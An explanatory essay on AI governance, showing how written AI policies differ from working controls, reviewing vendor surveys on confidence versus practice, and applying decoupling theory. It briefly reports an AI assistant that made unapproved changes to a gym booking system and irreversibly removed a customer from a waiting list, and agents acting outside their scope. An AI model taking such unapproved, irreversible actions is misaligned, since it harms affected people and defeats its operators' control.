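# Why organizations overestimate the protection their declared AI policies provide

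## What it takes for a written AI policy to protect anything

An AI policy is a written statement of what an organization's AI systems, and the people who use them, may do. Organizations adopt such policies to keep confidential data from leaking, to satisfy regulators and customers, and to limit software that now carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Whether a policy achieves any of this depends on technical and human arrangements outside the document, so someone who knows only the document can easily overestimate the protection it provides.

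Suppose a company forbids its AI agents to send customer data outside the company. One agent handles support requests by reading incoming messages, looking up accounts in the customer database and replying by email. A supplier asks which customers received a faulty part. The agent drafts a reply, attaches a spreadsheet of names and addresses, and is about to send it.

An AI agent here is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as sending mail or changing a database. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many, during the task. Two runs of the same task may therefore differ, and nobody can fully predict what the agent will do. The rule in the company example is a declared policy, meaning a written rule or stated commitment about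 what AI systems and their users may do. A control is anything in operation that prevents, detects or corrects a breach of such a rule, and the company may or may not have one.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US listed companies. Its standard on internal controls, *AS 2201*, separates preventive controls, which aim to keep an error or fraud from occurring, from detective controls, which aim to find one that has already occurred. For the support agent, a preventive control could be a check between the agent and the mail server that blocks any message carrying customer records. Allowing or blocking an action when the agent attempts it is called runtime enforcement. A detective control could be a log of sent mail that an employee reads the next morning. This is monitoring, and it would reveal the leak only after the supplier had received the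 spreadsheet.

Some actions are even harder to undo. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, commented on a press report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Monitoring would have revealed the removal but not restored the customer's place. Monitoring is still worth having because it may provide the only sign that prevention has failed, and the PCAOB notes that effective systems often combine monitoring with prevention.

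### From the rule to the protection

To protect anyone's data, the company has to turn the rule into a control that reaches the agents that could break it, is running when one of them tries, and works when it runs. Evidence of all this must also reach the people who rely on the control. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model* (2025), a scheme for measuring how well security controls reduce losses, calls this kind of dependence an AND relationship, in which one function brings no benefit unless another is operating too. A working control protects the data even without the evidence, but the evidence determines whether anyone knows the control works and whether anyone repairs it after it breaks.

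Turning the rule into a control is harder than it looks, because most governance documents don't specify how to do it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. One of its objectives is to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but it deliberately leaves the mechanism open, so someone still has to translate that objective into a decision about each action.

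The easiest way to apply a written policy is to paste it into the agent's instructions. An agent told never to email customer data without approval is statistically less likely to do it, as Kaptein and colleagues put it. But the model may ignore or misread the instruction, or an attacker may get it to disobey, and then nothing else prevents the agent from sending the email. Removing the agent's permission to send mail does stop the leak, but it also blocks every legitimate reply.

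Written rules do have some effect. The FAIR Institute counts policies among controls, under the heading of "defined expectations", because they shape people's decisions, and people who know a rule often follow it. But the institute's own example shows that knowing a rule may not be enough. One organization required staff to encrypt any email containing sensitive information. It had told them about the rule, and they could recognize sensitive information, but nobody had trained them to use the new encryption feature, and they kept sending the emails unencrypted.

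The next requirement is coverage, the share of agents, or of their actions, that a control reaches. A company can route an agent's mail through a check only if it knows the agent exists. An agent that is in use but missing from the company's inventory is often called a shadow agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that operators keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent missing from it. Registration does not guarantee coverage, however. The agencies warn that an agent's tools may work outside what the organization monitors, and that a faulty tool may leak data unnoticed.

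Auditors distinguish between two kinds of effectiveness when they assess whether a control works in the cases it covers. Design effectiveness is whether the control would do its job if it ran as described, and operating effectiveness is whether it did run as described over a period. If the mail check searches the text of each message for customer records but does not open attachments, the spreadsheet leaves the company even when the check runs as described, which is a failure of design. If the check does open attachments, but an engineer switched it off during a server migration and forgot to switch it on again, a soundly designed control has failed in operation. The PCAOB also counts a control as failing in operation when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly, as when a clerk reviews outgoing mail but is not allowed to hold a message back.

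Design effectiveness depends on the particular danger a control is meant to address. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, which calls it adequacy, gives the example of a handheld fire extinguisher, which is suitable for a small galley fire but of little use against a large fuel spill. Similarly, having a mail filter is weak evidence of protection until someone specifies which leak it is meant to stop. The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the US standards institute, has assessors check whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A control can meet the first two criteria without producing the desired outcome.

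Even a policy enforced by software can fail without the organization noticing, as a fault at Microsoft showed in early 2026. Microsoft 365 lets a company set a rule that keeps its AI assistant, Copilot, from processing email labelled confidential. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot process labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders anyway. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix in the second week of February. The specialist who wrote the article ran one of the affected systems and noticed nothing until a reader left a comment. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, so an administrator who tested the rule on a received message would have seen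 it work.

### Multiplying the steps

Because each step depends on the one before, the losses multiply. Suppose 70% of the company's agents are in its inventory, 60% of those send their mail through the check, and the check blocks 90% of the forbidden messages that reach it. If every agent is equally likely to attempt a violation, the share of violations the company stops is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378

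or about 38%. Of every 100 attempts, 30 come from unlisted agents and never meet the check. Another 28 come from listed agents whose mail takes some other route. The remaining 42 reach the check, which misses about 4. Nearly all the leakage happens where there is no check at all, so a better check hardly helps: a perfect one would raise the total only to 42%. Sending 90% of the listed agents through the existing check would raise it to 57%.

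The FAIR Institute similarly divides a control's effectiveness into capability (how well it does its job), coverage, and reliability (how consistently it performs when needed). *FAIR-CAM Controls*, by the software vendor SAFE, multiplies the three. In the mail example, coverage is 42%, capability is 90%, and the calculation assumes perfect reliability. If the check failed to run a tenth of the time, the total would fall to 34%.

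Simple multiplication treats the percentages as independent, so it is inaccurate when controls fail together or fail just when attempts are most frequent. *Control Physiology*, a computer simulation of a hospital facing ransomware, found that the controls' efficacy differed from the formula's figure by about 17%, partly because of correlation.

The example's weakest assumption is that violations are spread evenly across agents. An inventory counts agents, but the calculation needs the share of violations those agents attempt. Their share of all agents equals their share of violations only if all agents are equally prone to break the rule. The table keeps the company and the check the same and changes only who attempts the violations.

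| Who attempts the violations | From unlisted agents | From listed agents that bypass the check | From agents behind the check | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents equally | 30% | 28% | 42% | 38% |
| Each unlisted agent three times as often as a listed one | 56% | 18% | 26% | 24% |
| Each agent behind the check twice as often as any other | 21% | 20% | 59% | 53% |

There is some reason to fear the middle row, because when an employee sets up an agent without telling anyone, nobody else has reviewed what data it can open or where it can send that data. The bottom row is also possible if the company put its busiest and most sensitive agents behind the check first. The company can't tell from the inventory which row applies, because the agents that matter most to the answer are missing from it.

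### Believed and tested protection

Overestimation here means believed protection minus tested protection. Both are shares of attempted violations stopped, and they must refer to the same rule, agents and period. If a security chief believes the company stops 90% of attempts to send customer data outside, but it stops only 38% in tests, the overestimate is 52 percentage points. A negative result would mean that the company is safer than its managers think.

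The chief's 90% is correct for messages that reach the check, but the figure is 54% for violations by listed agents and 38% for all violations. A supplier's test report is likely to contain only the 90%, because the supplier tests the product and can't see the agents that never use it. The company's own testers can also overestimate protection. They might run seeded violation tests, which are harmless, deliberate breaches made to see whether the controls block or report them. If they run these only on agents in the inventory, they will get 54% instead of 38%, because they will miss violations by unlisted agents.

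Without such tests, people rely on the facts that the company has a policy, its managers are confident in it, and nobody knows of an incident, but none of these measures how much protection the policy provides.

Having a written AI policy doesn't show that a company is protected. A company with no inventory and no mail check could have the same policy and stop almost no violations. According to NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), control assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork".

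People's confidence in a policy depends on the information that has reached them. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking people gives the weakest evidence and performing the control again oneself gives the strongest, with watching the work and inspecting records in between. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. In the subtraction above, confidence is the believed figure, so the tested figure must come from another source.

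A clean incident record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends both on how many breaches happened and on how many of those anyone noticed. In the example with the even spread, suppose the agents attempt ten violations a year. The company blocks about four and about six get through, nearly all of them from agents the check doesn't cover. If staff review only the check's log, and find half of the violations it missed there, they will learn of a breach about once in five years. In a typical year, the report to management will list four blocked attempts and no incidents, which looks like a success.

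Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. One leaked spreadsheet disproves the belief that everyone always follows the rule, but six leaks could occur in a year when nobody notices any. Similarly, the PCAOB does not let auditors of company accounts infer that a control works from the absence of errors. They have to test the control directly, although the absence of errors may inform how much testing they do. How much evidence a year without a detected breach provides depends on the chance that someone would have noticed one, which is about one in thirty in this company.

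## What surveys of companies show about confidence and practice

Surveys are the main source of evidence on how companies govern their AI agents. None of the surveys discussed here tested any controls, so they can't show how much a company overestimates its protection. But several asked the same people how confident they were and what their organizations did. Their answers show whether respondents could name any practice that supported their confidence.

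### Belief and practice among the same respondents

Enterprise Management Associates, a technology analyst firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells security software for AI agents. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said their agents received least-privilege access, meaning only the access their tasks require.

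These two percentages are enough to work out how many people must have given both answers. Only 6% were not confident. Even if all of them were among the 67.3% who did not report least privilege, the share of respondents who were confident without it was at least

94 + 67.3 − 100 = 61.3%

The overlap can't exceed 67.3% either, so the range is narrow, and a leader's confidence barely predicted whether the organization limited its agents' access. Regardless of how the unconfident 6% answered the question about access, between 28% and 35% of the confident respondents came from organizations that used least privilege, compared with 33% of the whole sample.

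These findings don't prove that any particular respondent was wrong. According to TechInformed, the question about practice concerned new agents, while the question about confidence concerned agents in general. A company could give each new agent broad access and reduce it later. Some agents also need broad access, such as one that searches all of a company's documents. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the organizations as "deploying or evaluating" agents, so some respondents may have been describing plans.

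The size of the overlap also depends on who counts as confident. SecureWorld splits the 94% into 48.5% who were "very confident" and 45.5% who were "somewhat confident". Someone who is somewhat confident may have serious doubts. If only the very confident count, the minimum overlap falls from 61% to 16%.

The contradiction is harder to explain where nobody routinely checked access. Of the respondents without least privilege, the largest group (38.1% of the sample) gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, and those reviews might have found nothing excessive. But 7.9% of the sample gave agents broad access that was rarely or never reviewed, nearly 11% gave them all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process. These three groups make up about 28% of the sample, and at least 22% of all respondents were both in one of them and confident. Their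 agents may have had the right access by luck, but these practices gave the respondents little reason to think so.

Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence, suspects that such confidence is "usually measuring compliance, not cyber". People complete an approval process and assume it has made them secure. This is a vendor's interpretation, but the answers to another of EMA's questions fit it. Asked about a rule that every agent must have its own identifiable account, 54.5% said their organization required and enforced it, while another 32.2% said it was required on paper but enforced inconsistently. The latter group knew the rule was not fully working, so they were not overestimating it, at least on this point.

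EMA also found some evidence that governance affects what companies do. Among respondents, 67.8% said a security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment. Such a review can keep a dangerous agent from starting work, but it does not limit what an approved agent does afterwards. Only 34.2% of respondents checked an agent's authorization when it attempted an action.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit organization for security education, found a similar mismatch in companies' visibility into agents. In January 2026, the Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells software that discovers and controls agents. Of these, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year, so at least 50% had done both.

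However, finding an unknown agent is ambiguous evidence, because a company that searches its systems every week will find agents that a company that never searches will miss. The alliance's headline was that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but agents are no longer unknown once discovered. A discovery suggests overconfidence if the respondent was already confident while the agent was running unseen, but not if the respondent became confident after cleaning up. The alliance asked about confidence only once, so its results can't separate these cases. Repeated discoveries would be stronger evidence of overconfidence, and 41% of respondents reported them, but as few as 9% of respondents may have reported both repeated discoveries and high confidence.

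Two-thirds (66%) of the same respondents said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. When an agent exceeded its scope, 11% blocked the action automatically, 38% required human approval, and 24% only required a log entry. Even if every organization that blocked the action or required approval had guardrails, at least 17% of the sample had guardrails but used neither measure.

### Companies with a policy they can't fully apply

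Almost all large companies now have a written AI policy. In September, the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) announced that controls at the organizations it surveyed were not keeping pace with their deployment of AI. EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Of these, 98% said they had a formal AI governance policy, and 26% said they could not detect unauthorized agents in their own systems. At least 24% therefore reported having a policy but being unable to detect some of the agents that might break it.

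The share of companies that miss unauthorized agents is probably higher than 26%, because a company that doesn't realize it is missing them will answer that it can detect them.

In EY's survey, 47% of respondents also acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports the same figure. At least 45% of the companies therefore had a policy and had knowingly bypassed their own governance process. This is stronger evidence than a mismatch between two opinions, because respondents had little reason to falsely admit something embarrassing. But it doesn't show how often companies bypassed governance, since a company that skipped one review counts the same as one that skips them every week.

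Because 98% of the 202 companies had an AI policy, having one barely distinguishes one company from another. Only about four had none, which is too few to show what policies achieve by comparing them with the rest. At least 34% of the sample had both a policy and an AI incident with material negative effects.

A later survey by EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders about coverage, which is closer to actual protection. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), only 6% said they had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, while 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. At least 35% therefore gave agents that authority without all three capabilities across most of their agents. Some of these organizations may have covered the agents that make those decisions,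 but the figures don't show whether they did.

### What executives believe and what employees do

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* compares executives' beliefs with employees' accounts of their own behavior. Okta, which sells software that controls access to company systems, hired a research firm that surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers across seven countries in March 2026. Of the executives, 90% were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly. Of the workers, 52% said they had used an AI tool without approval, and 24% said they did so regularly.

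The overlap between these two percentages can't be calculated, because they come from different groups of people. Okta does not report that the workers were employed by the executives' companies. In principle, the confident executives could run well-controlled companies while the workers using unapproved tools were employed elsewhere. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it means the survey can't show how many executives were wrong about their own staff.

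The wording of Okta's survey question also makes the gap look larger. Okta asked workers whether they had "ever" used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from the IT or security team. Someone who once tried a chatbot at a company with no rule against it would have to answer yes. The question also covered all AI tools, most of which are less dangerous than an agent that can change a database. An executive with good visibility may know about unapproved use and tolerate it.

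Ignorance of the rules explains little of workers' use of unapproved tools. Only 6% of those who used such tools said they hadn't known they needed approval, while 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts and 78% said their team already used the tool and considered this normal. Many of them must therefore have known that approval was expected, even though 57% of all the workers found their employer's AI policies unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Among executives, 65% thought the policies were very clear.

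The results also varied by country. Two-thirds of American workers had used unapproved tools, compared with 31% in France and 32% in Germany. Okta suggests that executives' confidence is better founded in those two countries. These national figures come from small groups, however. France and Germany each supplied about 10% of respondents, which would be around 49 workers per country if workers were distributed like the full sample.

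Comparing answers from the same executives avoids the problem of comparing people at different employers. Among executives, 96% were confident that their identity management systems could secure AI agents and other non-human accounts, but only 34% said their organization always applied the same security controls to its digital workers as to its human ones. At least 62% were therefore confident without applying the same controls consistently. This may be reasonable in some cases, since an agent can need different controls from a person. Fingerprint checks, for example, don't work for software.

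### Do confident organizations have fewer incidents?

If confidence reflected real protection, confident organizations should have fewer incidents than doubtful ones. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, has published the most detailed figures on this, from a survey of 750 people responsible for data or AI programs. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) lists the survey as commissioned by AvePoint and published in June.

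AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 72% of respondents who were "very confident" of preventing unauthorized data access had an AI-related incident of that kind in the past year, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident". AvePoint concludes that confidence "may be functioning as a risk indicator rather than a protective factor", but its figures suggest the opposite, because the most confident group was less likely to have had an incident. With groups of about 380 and 240 people, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large in a random sample (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 18 percentage points).

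Testing AvePoint's conclusion also requires the incident rate among the less confident respondents, about 17% of the sample (130 people), which the report doesn't give. The two confident groups together had a rate of about 68%. Confidence would be a warning sign if the rate among the less confident was 50%, but if it was 85%, confidence would suggest somewhat better protection, though it would still be a poor guarantee. The published figures do show that incidents were common even among organizations that thought they could prevent them.

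The *2026 State of AI and Identity Report* is a survey by FusionAuth, a vendor of identity software. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* summarizes its main finding as the organizations that feel most prepared "getting hit the hardest". The summary gives no incident rates by level of confidence, so it does not show how large the difference is. The survey also concerns identity-related incidents, a narrower subject than AvePoint's.

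Even complete figures from both surveys would be hard to interpret, because organizations can report only the incidents they notice. Suppose that 80% of AvePoint's very confident organizations and 80% of its extremely confident ones had an incident. If 90% of the affected very confident organizations and 77.5% of the affected extremely confident ones noticed, the reported rates would be 72% and 62%, as in the survey. The extremely confident organizations would then look safer only because they missed more incidents. Better detection could also explain FusionAuth's result, if the organizations that felt most prepared had invested in finding incidents that others overlooked.

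The number of agents a company runs also affects how many incidents it reports. If each agent has a 2% chance of causing a noticed incident in a year, independently of the others, a company with 10 agents has an 18% chance of at least one, and a company with 50 has a 64% chance. The company with 50 agents may also have more experience, better controls and more confidence, and still report more incidents. A fair comparison would use incidents per agent or, better, per action.

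The surveys asked about incidents over the past year but about confidence at the time of answering. A company that had a leak in the spring and fixed its controls in the summer might have good reason to be confident by the autumn.

The surveys also define incidents differently. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, counted incidents that companies had "experienced or suspected". In its December survey, EY counted any agent problem or near miss that required someone to intervene or repair something. The table shows how much the definition can affect the results.

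| Survey | What counted | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|
| EY, September, reported by Neely | AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |
| Okta | AI-related security incident or close call | 58% |
| EMA, reported by SecureWorld | Agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Incident related to AI agents | 65% |
| FusionAuth | Confirmed incident related to AI and identity, excluding near misses | 65% |
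| Gravitee | Experienced or suspected security or privacy incident involving agents | 88% |
| AvePoint | At least one security breach due to agents | 88% |
| EY, December | Agent problem or near miss needing intervention or repair | 99% |

The matching 65% figures from three surveys don't confirm one another, because not all of them include near misses. EMA's figure combines 29% with measurable harm and 36% with near misses. FusionAuth counted near misses separately, and including them would have raised its figure to 88%.

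AvePoint's definition of a breach is especially loose. Its list of agent breaches includes cases where poor logging hindered an investigation. Its separate list for generative AI includes inaccurate content and the detection of an unapproved AI assistant. Because detection counts as a breach, an organization that does the kind of monitoring AvePoint recommends can report more breaches than one that never looks for unapproved assistants.

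### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of similar people have found opposite levels of confidence. In Okta's survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organization could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. In another 2026 survey, by Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity vendor Saviynt, 95% of respondents doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of agents, according to Dataconomy. The respondents were 235 security chiefs and other senior security leaders at large enterprises.

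Part of the explanation may be who answered. The executives Okta surveyed included chief executives and vice presidents as well as technology chiefs, and the people who run security may know more about where it fails. The questions also differed. Containing an agent is harder than detecting it, so someone who could do only one might reasonably express doubt when asked about their ability to "detect or contain" an agent.

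Okta's research shows a similar split. In its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 47% of 306 security executives were confident that they could identify all the AI agents in their environment, compared with the 90% of executives who were confident in their visibility into AI tools. The word "all" sets a much higher standard, because someone who can see nine agents out of ten might claim good visibility but couldn't claim to identify them all. Similarly, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token, but in another of its surveys only 16% were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents.

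Many security leaders readily admit doubts when asked specific questions, so it is risky to conclude from these results that companies in general are overconfident. It is safer to conclude that people express confidence in broad statements about their organization and much less confidence in its particular abilities. A board that asks only whether the company's agents are under control is therefore likely to get a reassuring answer.

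How analysts group the answers matters almost as much. The consulting and accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 78% of business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that the firm surveyed 950 senior leaders in February and March. Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026) turned this into a prediction of failure. But a leader who was fairly sure of passing would count towards the 78%, and nobody audited the companies.

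EMA's results would look very different under Grant Thornton's grouping. Only 48.5% of EMA's respondents were very confident about their agents' access, so 51.5% lacked strong confidence. The same answers could be reported as "94% trust their agents" or "most security leaders have doubts about their agents". Similarly, a survey in which most companies expect to pass an audit need not conflict with Grant Thornton's, because people who are somewhat confident would count as expecting to pass in one and as lacking strong confidence in the other.

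Grant Thornton also asked what companies had done, which is more informative than a forecast about an audit. According to Intelligibberish, 73% of organizations were piloting or scaling autonomous AI, but only 20% had tested what happens when it fails. If both percentages refer to the full sample, at least 53% were doing so without having tested this.

Some survey questions are so broad that almost any answer is compatible with good or bad protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. A manager could agree that their company's controls need to work better whether those controls stop 95% of violations or 5%.

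### Who pays for the surveys, and who answers them

Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Cequence sells security for agents, Token agent discovery, Okta identity management and AvePoint governance tools. EY advertises its AI accountability consulting in *Know Your AI* (2023). It also reported that 92% of the companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. That may well be true, but EY provides assurance services.

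A sponsor can influence a survey without falsifying the numbers, by choosing what to ask and which result to put in the headline. Token financed the Cloud Security Alliance's survey and helped write its questionnaire, although the alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Readers can correct for some of this influence by checking the question that respondents answered. For example, SecureWorld reports that 47% of EMA's respondents "cannot reliably inventory" their agents, whereas TechInformed describes them as lacking an automated, centralized inventory. A company with a carefully maintained spreadsheet would fit TechInformed's description but perhaps not SecureWorld's.

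Sponsorship could push the confidence figures in either direction. A vendor can use high confidence to warn of complacency, as Okta does, or low confidence to present the problem as one that customers already recognize. Vendors have a more consistent interest in reporting poor practice, because they have little to sell to companies whose controls already work. This makes the practice figures more suspect than the confidence figures. But respondents may exaggerate how well their organizations follow good practice, which would make the real gap between confidence and practice larger than the reported one.

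The choice of respondents also limits the results. In EMA's survey, 91% worked in technology functions, 71% worked for organizations with headquarters in North America, and every organization had at least 1,000 employees, so the results may not apply to a small European retailer. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points around the 32.7% with least privilege, which is small compared with the gap between 33% and 94%. The larger uncertainty is whether those who agreed to answer resemble those who didn't, and a bigger sample of the same kind of people wouldn't remove it.

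Some samples also leave out the organizations needed for a comparison. IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report covers only organizations that have suffered a breach. Suppose 80% of them lacked a certain control. If only 40% of all companies lack it, the control might matter a great deal, but if 80% of all companies lack it, the figure is no evidence that the control helps. Readers can't tell which is true from a sample of breached companies alone, though they can still learn what a breach costs and how long people took to discover it.

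Respondents also seem to guess sometimes. In AvePoint's survey, 84.1% said that their organization managed at least one petabyte of data, and at least 30% worked for organizations with 50 to 500 employees. So at least 14% reported a petabyte or more at an organization of that size, which is at least two terabytes per employee. A hospital that stores medical scans might need that much, but some respondents probably didn't know the answer. They may also have guessed about their agents. AvePoint let respondents say they didn't know on some questions, and the share who didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Over the same period, the share who were very or extremely confident of preventing unauthorized data access rose from 75.5% to 82.6%.

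### How two of Gravitee's figures changed as they spread

Gravitee's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* is one of the most widely repeated surveys, but accounts of it contradict one another. Gravitee announced in its press release that 47% of agents were "not actively monitored and not secured", but longform.social gives the average as 53%. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks on the programming site DEV Community, treats 47.1% as the share of agents that companies did monitor or secure.

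The last two figures, 47.1% and 53%, add up to about 100%, so the press release probably reversed the result and reported the monitored share as the unmonitored one. The two shares differ by only about six points, so the mistake hardly changes the overall impression.

Gravitee's estimate that large companies run three million agents needs more caution. According to longform.social, Gravitee multiplied the average of 36.9 agents per company by government estimates of 77,000 US and 8,250 UK businesses with at least 250 employees. The result, about 3.1 million, is accurate only if the surveyed companies use as many agents on average as the rest. Gravitee then multiplied this total by the percentage of agents that are unmonitored to get about 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue".

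That second step is unsound, because averaging companies' monitoring rates doesn't give the share of all agents that are monitored. If one company monitors all of its 10 agents and another monitors none of its 90, the average rate is 50%, but 90% of the agents are unmonitored. The average could also understate monitoring if the companies with the most agents monitor the largest share of them.

The visibility figure is also doubtful. According to VentureBeat, Gravitee's survey of 919 executives and practitioners found that 82% of executives say their policies protect them from unauthorized agent actions, but only 21% have runtime visibility into what their agents are doing. Together, these findings would be strong evidence of overconfidence. But nocode.tech (2026), which gives the same sample size, reports Gravitee's visibility figure as 24.4%, and as a measure of full visibility into how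 agents communicate with each other.

The 21% resembles a result from another vendor, Akto. Its survey of just over 100 security leaders and architects, *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), found that 21% of organizations had a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of their agents and the connections those agents use to reach outside tools. Akto's press release called this "visibility", although a list of agents doesn't show what they are doing. Akto also reported that 79% lacked a governance policy for agent permissions and monitoring. Because the two figures add up to 100%, they may come from a single question.

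VentureBeat's 21% may come from Akto, although Gravitee could have obtained the same percentage from a separate question. If the number is Akto's, VentureBeat is comparing one group's confidence in 2026 with another group's inventories in 2025, so no overlap can be calculated. Using Gravitee's own 24.4% instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the 82% describes only executives, while Gravitee's sample also included practitioners.

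## Why organizations adopt rules that do not change the work

In EY's survey, 98% of large US companies had an AI policy, and nearly half admitted bypassing their own governance process to meet a deadline. Companies that bypass the process still pay to write the policy and train people in it, so they must get something in return. Sociologists have studied similar cases since the 1970s, and their main explanation is that outsiders reward an organization for having a rule, whether or not the rule changes the work.

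### What a visible rule earns

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) pointed out that researchers kept finding rules that people broke and decisions that nobody carried out. The rules therefore needed an explanation besides coordination, which most theorists had assumed was why organizations have departments, policies and procedures.

Meyer and Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt rules that do not change the work in order to gain legitimacy, meaning that others regard them as proper and responsible. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organization should have, and an organization that has these things gains trust, money and protection from blame. In one of their examples, an organization needs a No Smoking sign to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Companies also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody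 reads, and a manager whose plan fails can point to the analysis to show that the decision was prudent. In the same way, a company can point to its AI policy after a leak to show that it had forbidden what its agent did.

Problems start when an organization applies a general rule to particular cases. The company with the support agent forbids its agents to share customer data with outsiders, but a courier needs the customer's address. The company couldn't deliver anything if it applied the rule literally, but it would lose the approval that came with the rule if it dropped it. Admitting that the rule doesn't fit the work, or promising a better one, would discredit the current rule.

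Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations keep both the rule and the work by loosening the connection between them, which they called decoupling. Managers leave exceptions to their staff, who settle them informally. Inspection would produce a record of violations, so the organization inspects little or turns inspection into a formality. Instead, people rely on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly. Boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies also often accept an organization's credentials at face value, because that is more predictable than checking.

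Meyer and Rowan illustrated this argument and suggested ways to test it, but they didn't test it themselves. They also limited its scope, because when customers can easily judge a product, they inspect it, and the organization has to keep its rules in line with its work. An AI agent's work is easy to judge in some respects and hard in others. Managers can count the support requests it closes each day, but hardly anyone can tell whether its emails contained data they shouldn't have. The theory therefore suggests that a company will closely manage how fast the agent works but only loosely manage whether it keeps data confidential.

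Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or unintentional. An unintentional gap could easily emerge when head office writes an AI policy and forty teams interpret it.

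### Rules that nobody follows and rules that don't help

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, a formal rule exists but people don't follow it in their daily work. In means-ends decoupling, people follow the rule but it doesn't produce the intended result.

Suppose a company's policy requires the security team to approve every new agent. If the sales team connects an agent to the customer database without asking, practice departs from policy. Now suppose every team fills in a risk form, and the security team reads and signs each one, but the form covers only which model the agent uses and what it is for, not where it can send data. An agent can still email a spreadsheet of customers to a supplier, even though every team has followed the policy.

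Stricter discipline would help when a sales team fails to submit a required form, but it would only produce more forms when the form itself is useless. An auditor who checks whether every team submitted its form would catch the sales team but would not notice that the form is useless. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that research on corporate social responsibility needs to move from studying whether companies carry out their programs to studying how those programs affect society and the environment.

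Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling is the more common and consequential form. When nobody can easily see whether an activity serves its goal, organizations add monitoring and evaluation. Their structures grow more complex, they keep reforming themselves, and they often divert resources from the goal. After a leak, for example, the company might lengthen the risk form and set up a committee to review the forms, using up the time its engineers needed to build a mail check.

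### How a symbol becomes the test of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how courts can come to accept visible structures as compliance. Her account starts with a vague law, such as one that forbids discrimination without specifying what an employer must do. Employers respond by setting up grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these as protection against lawsuits, and other employers copy them. Judges eventually treat the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer obeyed the law, so employers help to define what the law requires of them.

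Edelman's evidence comes from employment law, so applying it to AI is a prediction. A law or contract that requires "appropriate safeguards" for AI would also leave organizations to decide what counts as compliance, and a written policy would be an obvious choice.

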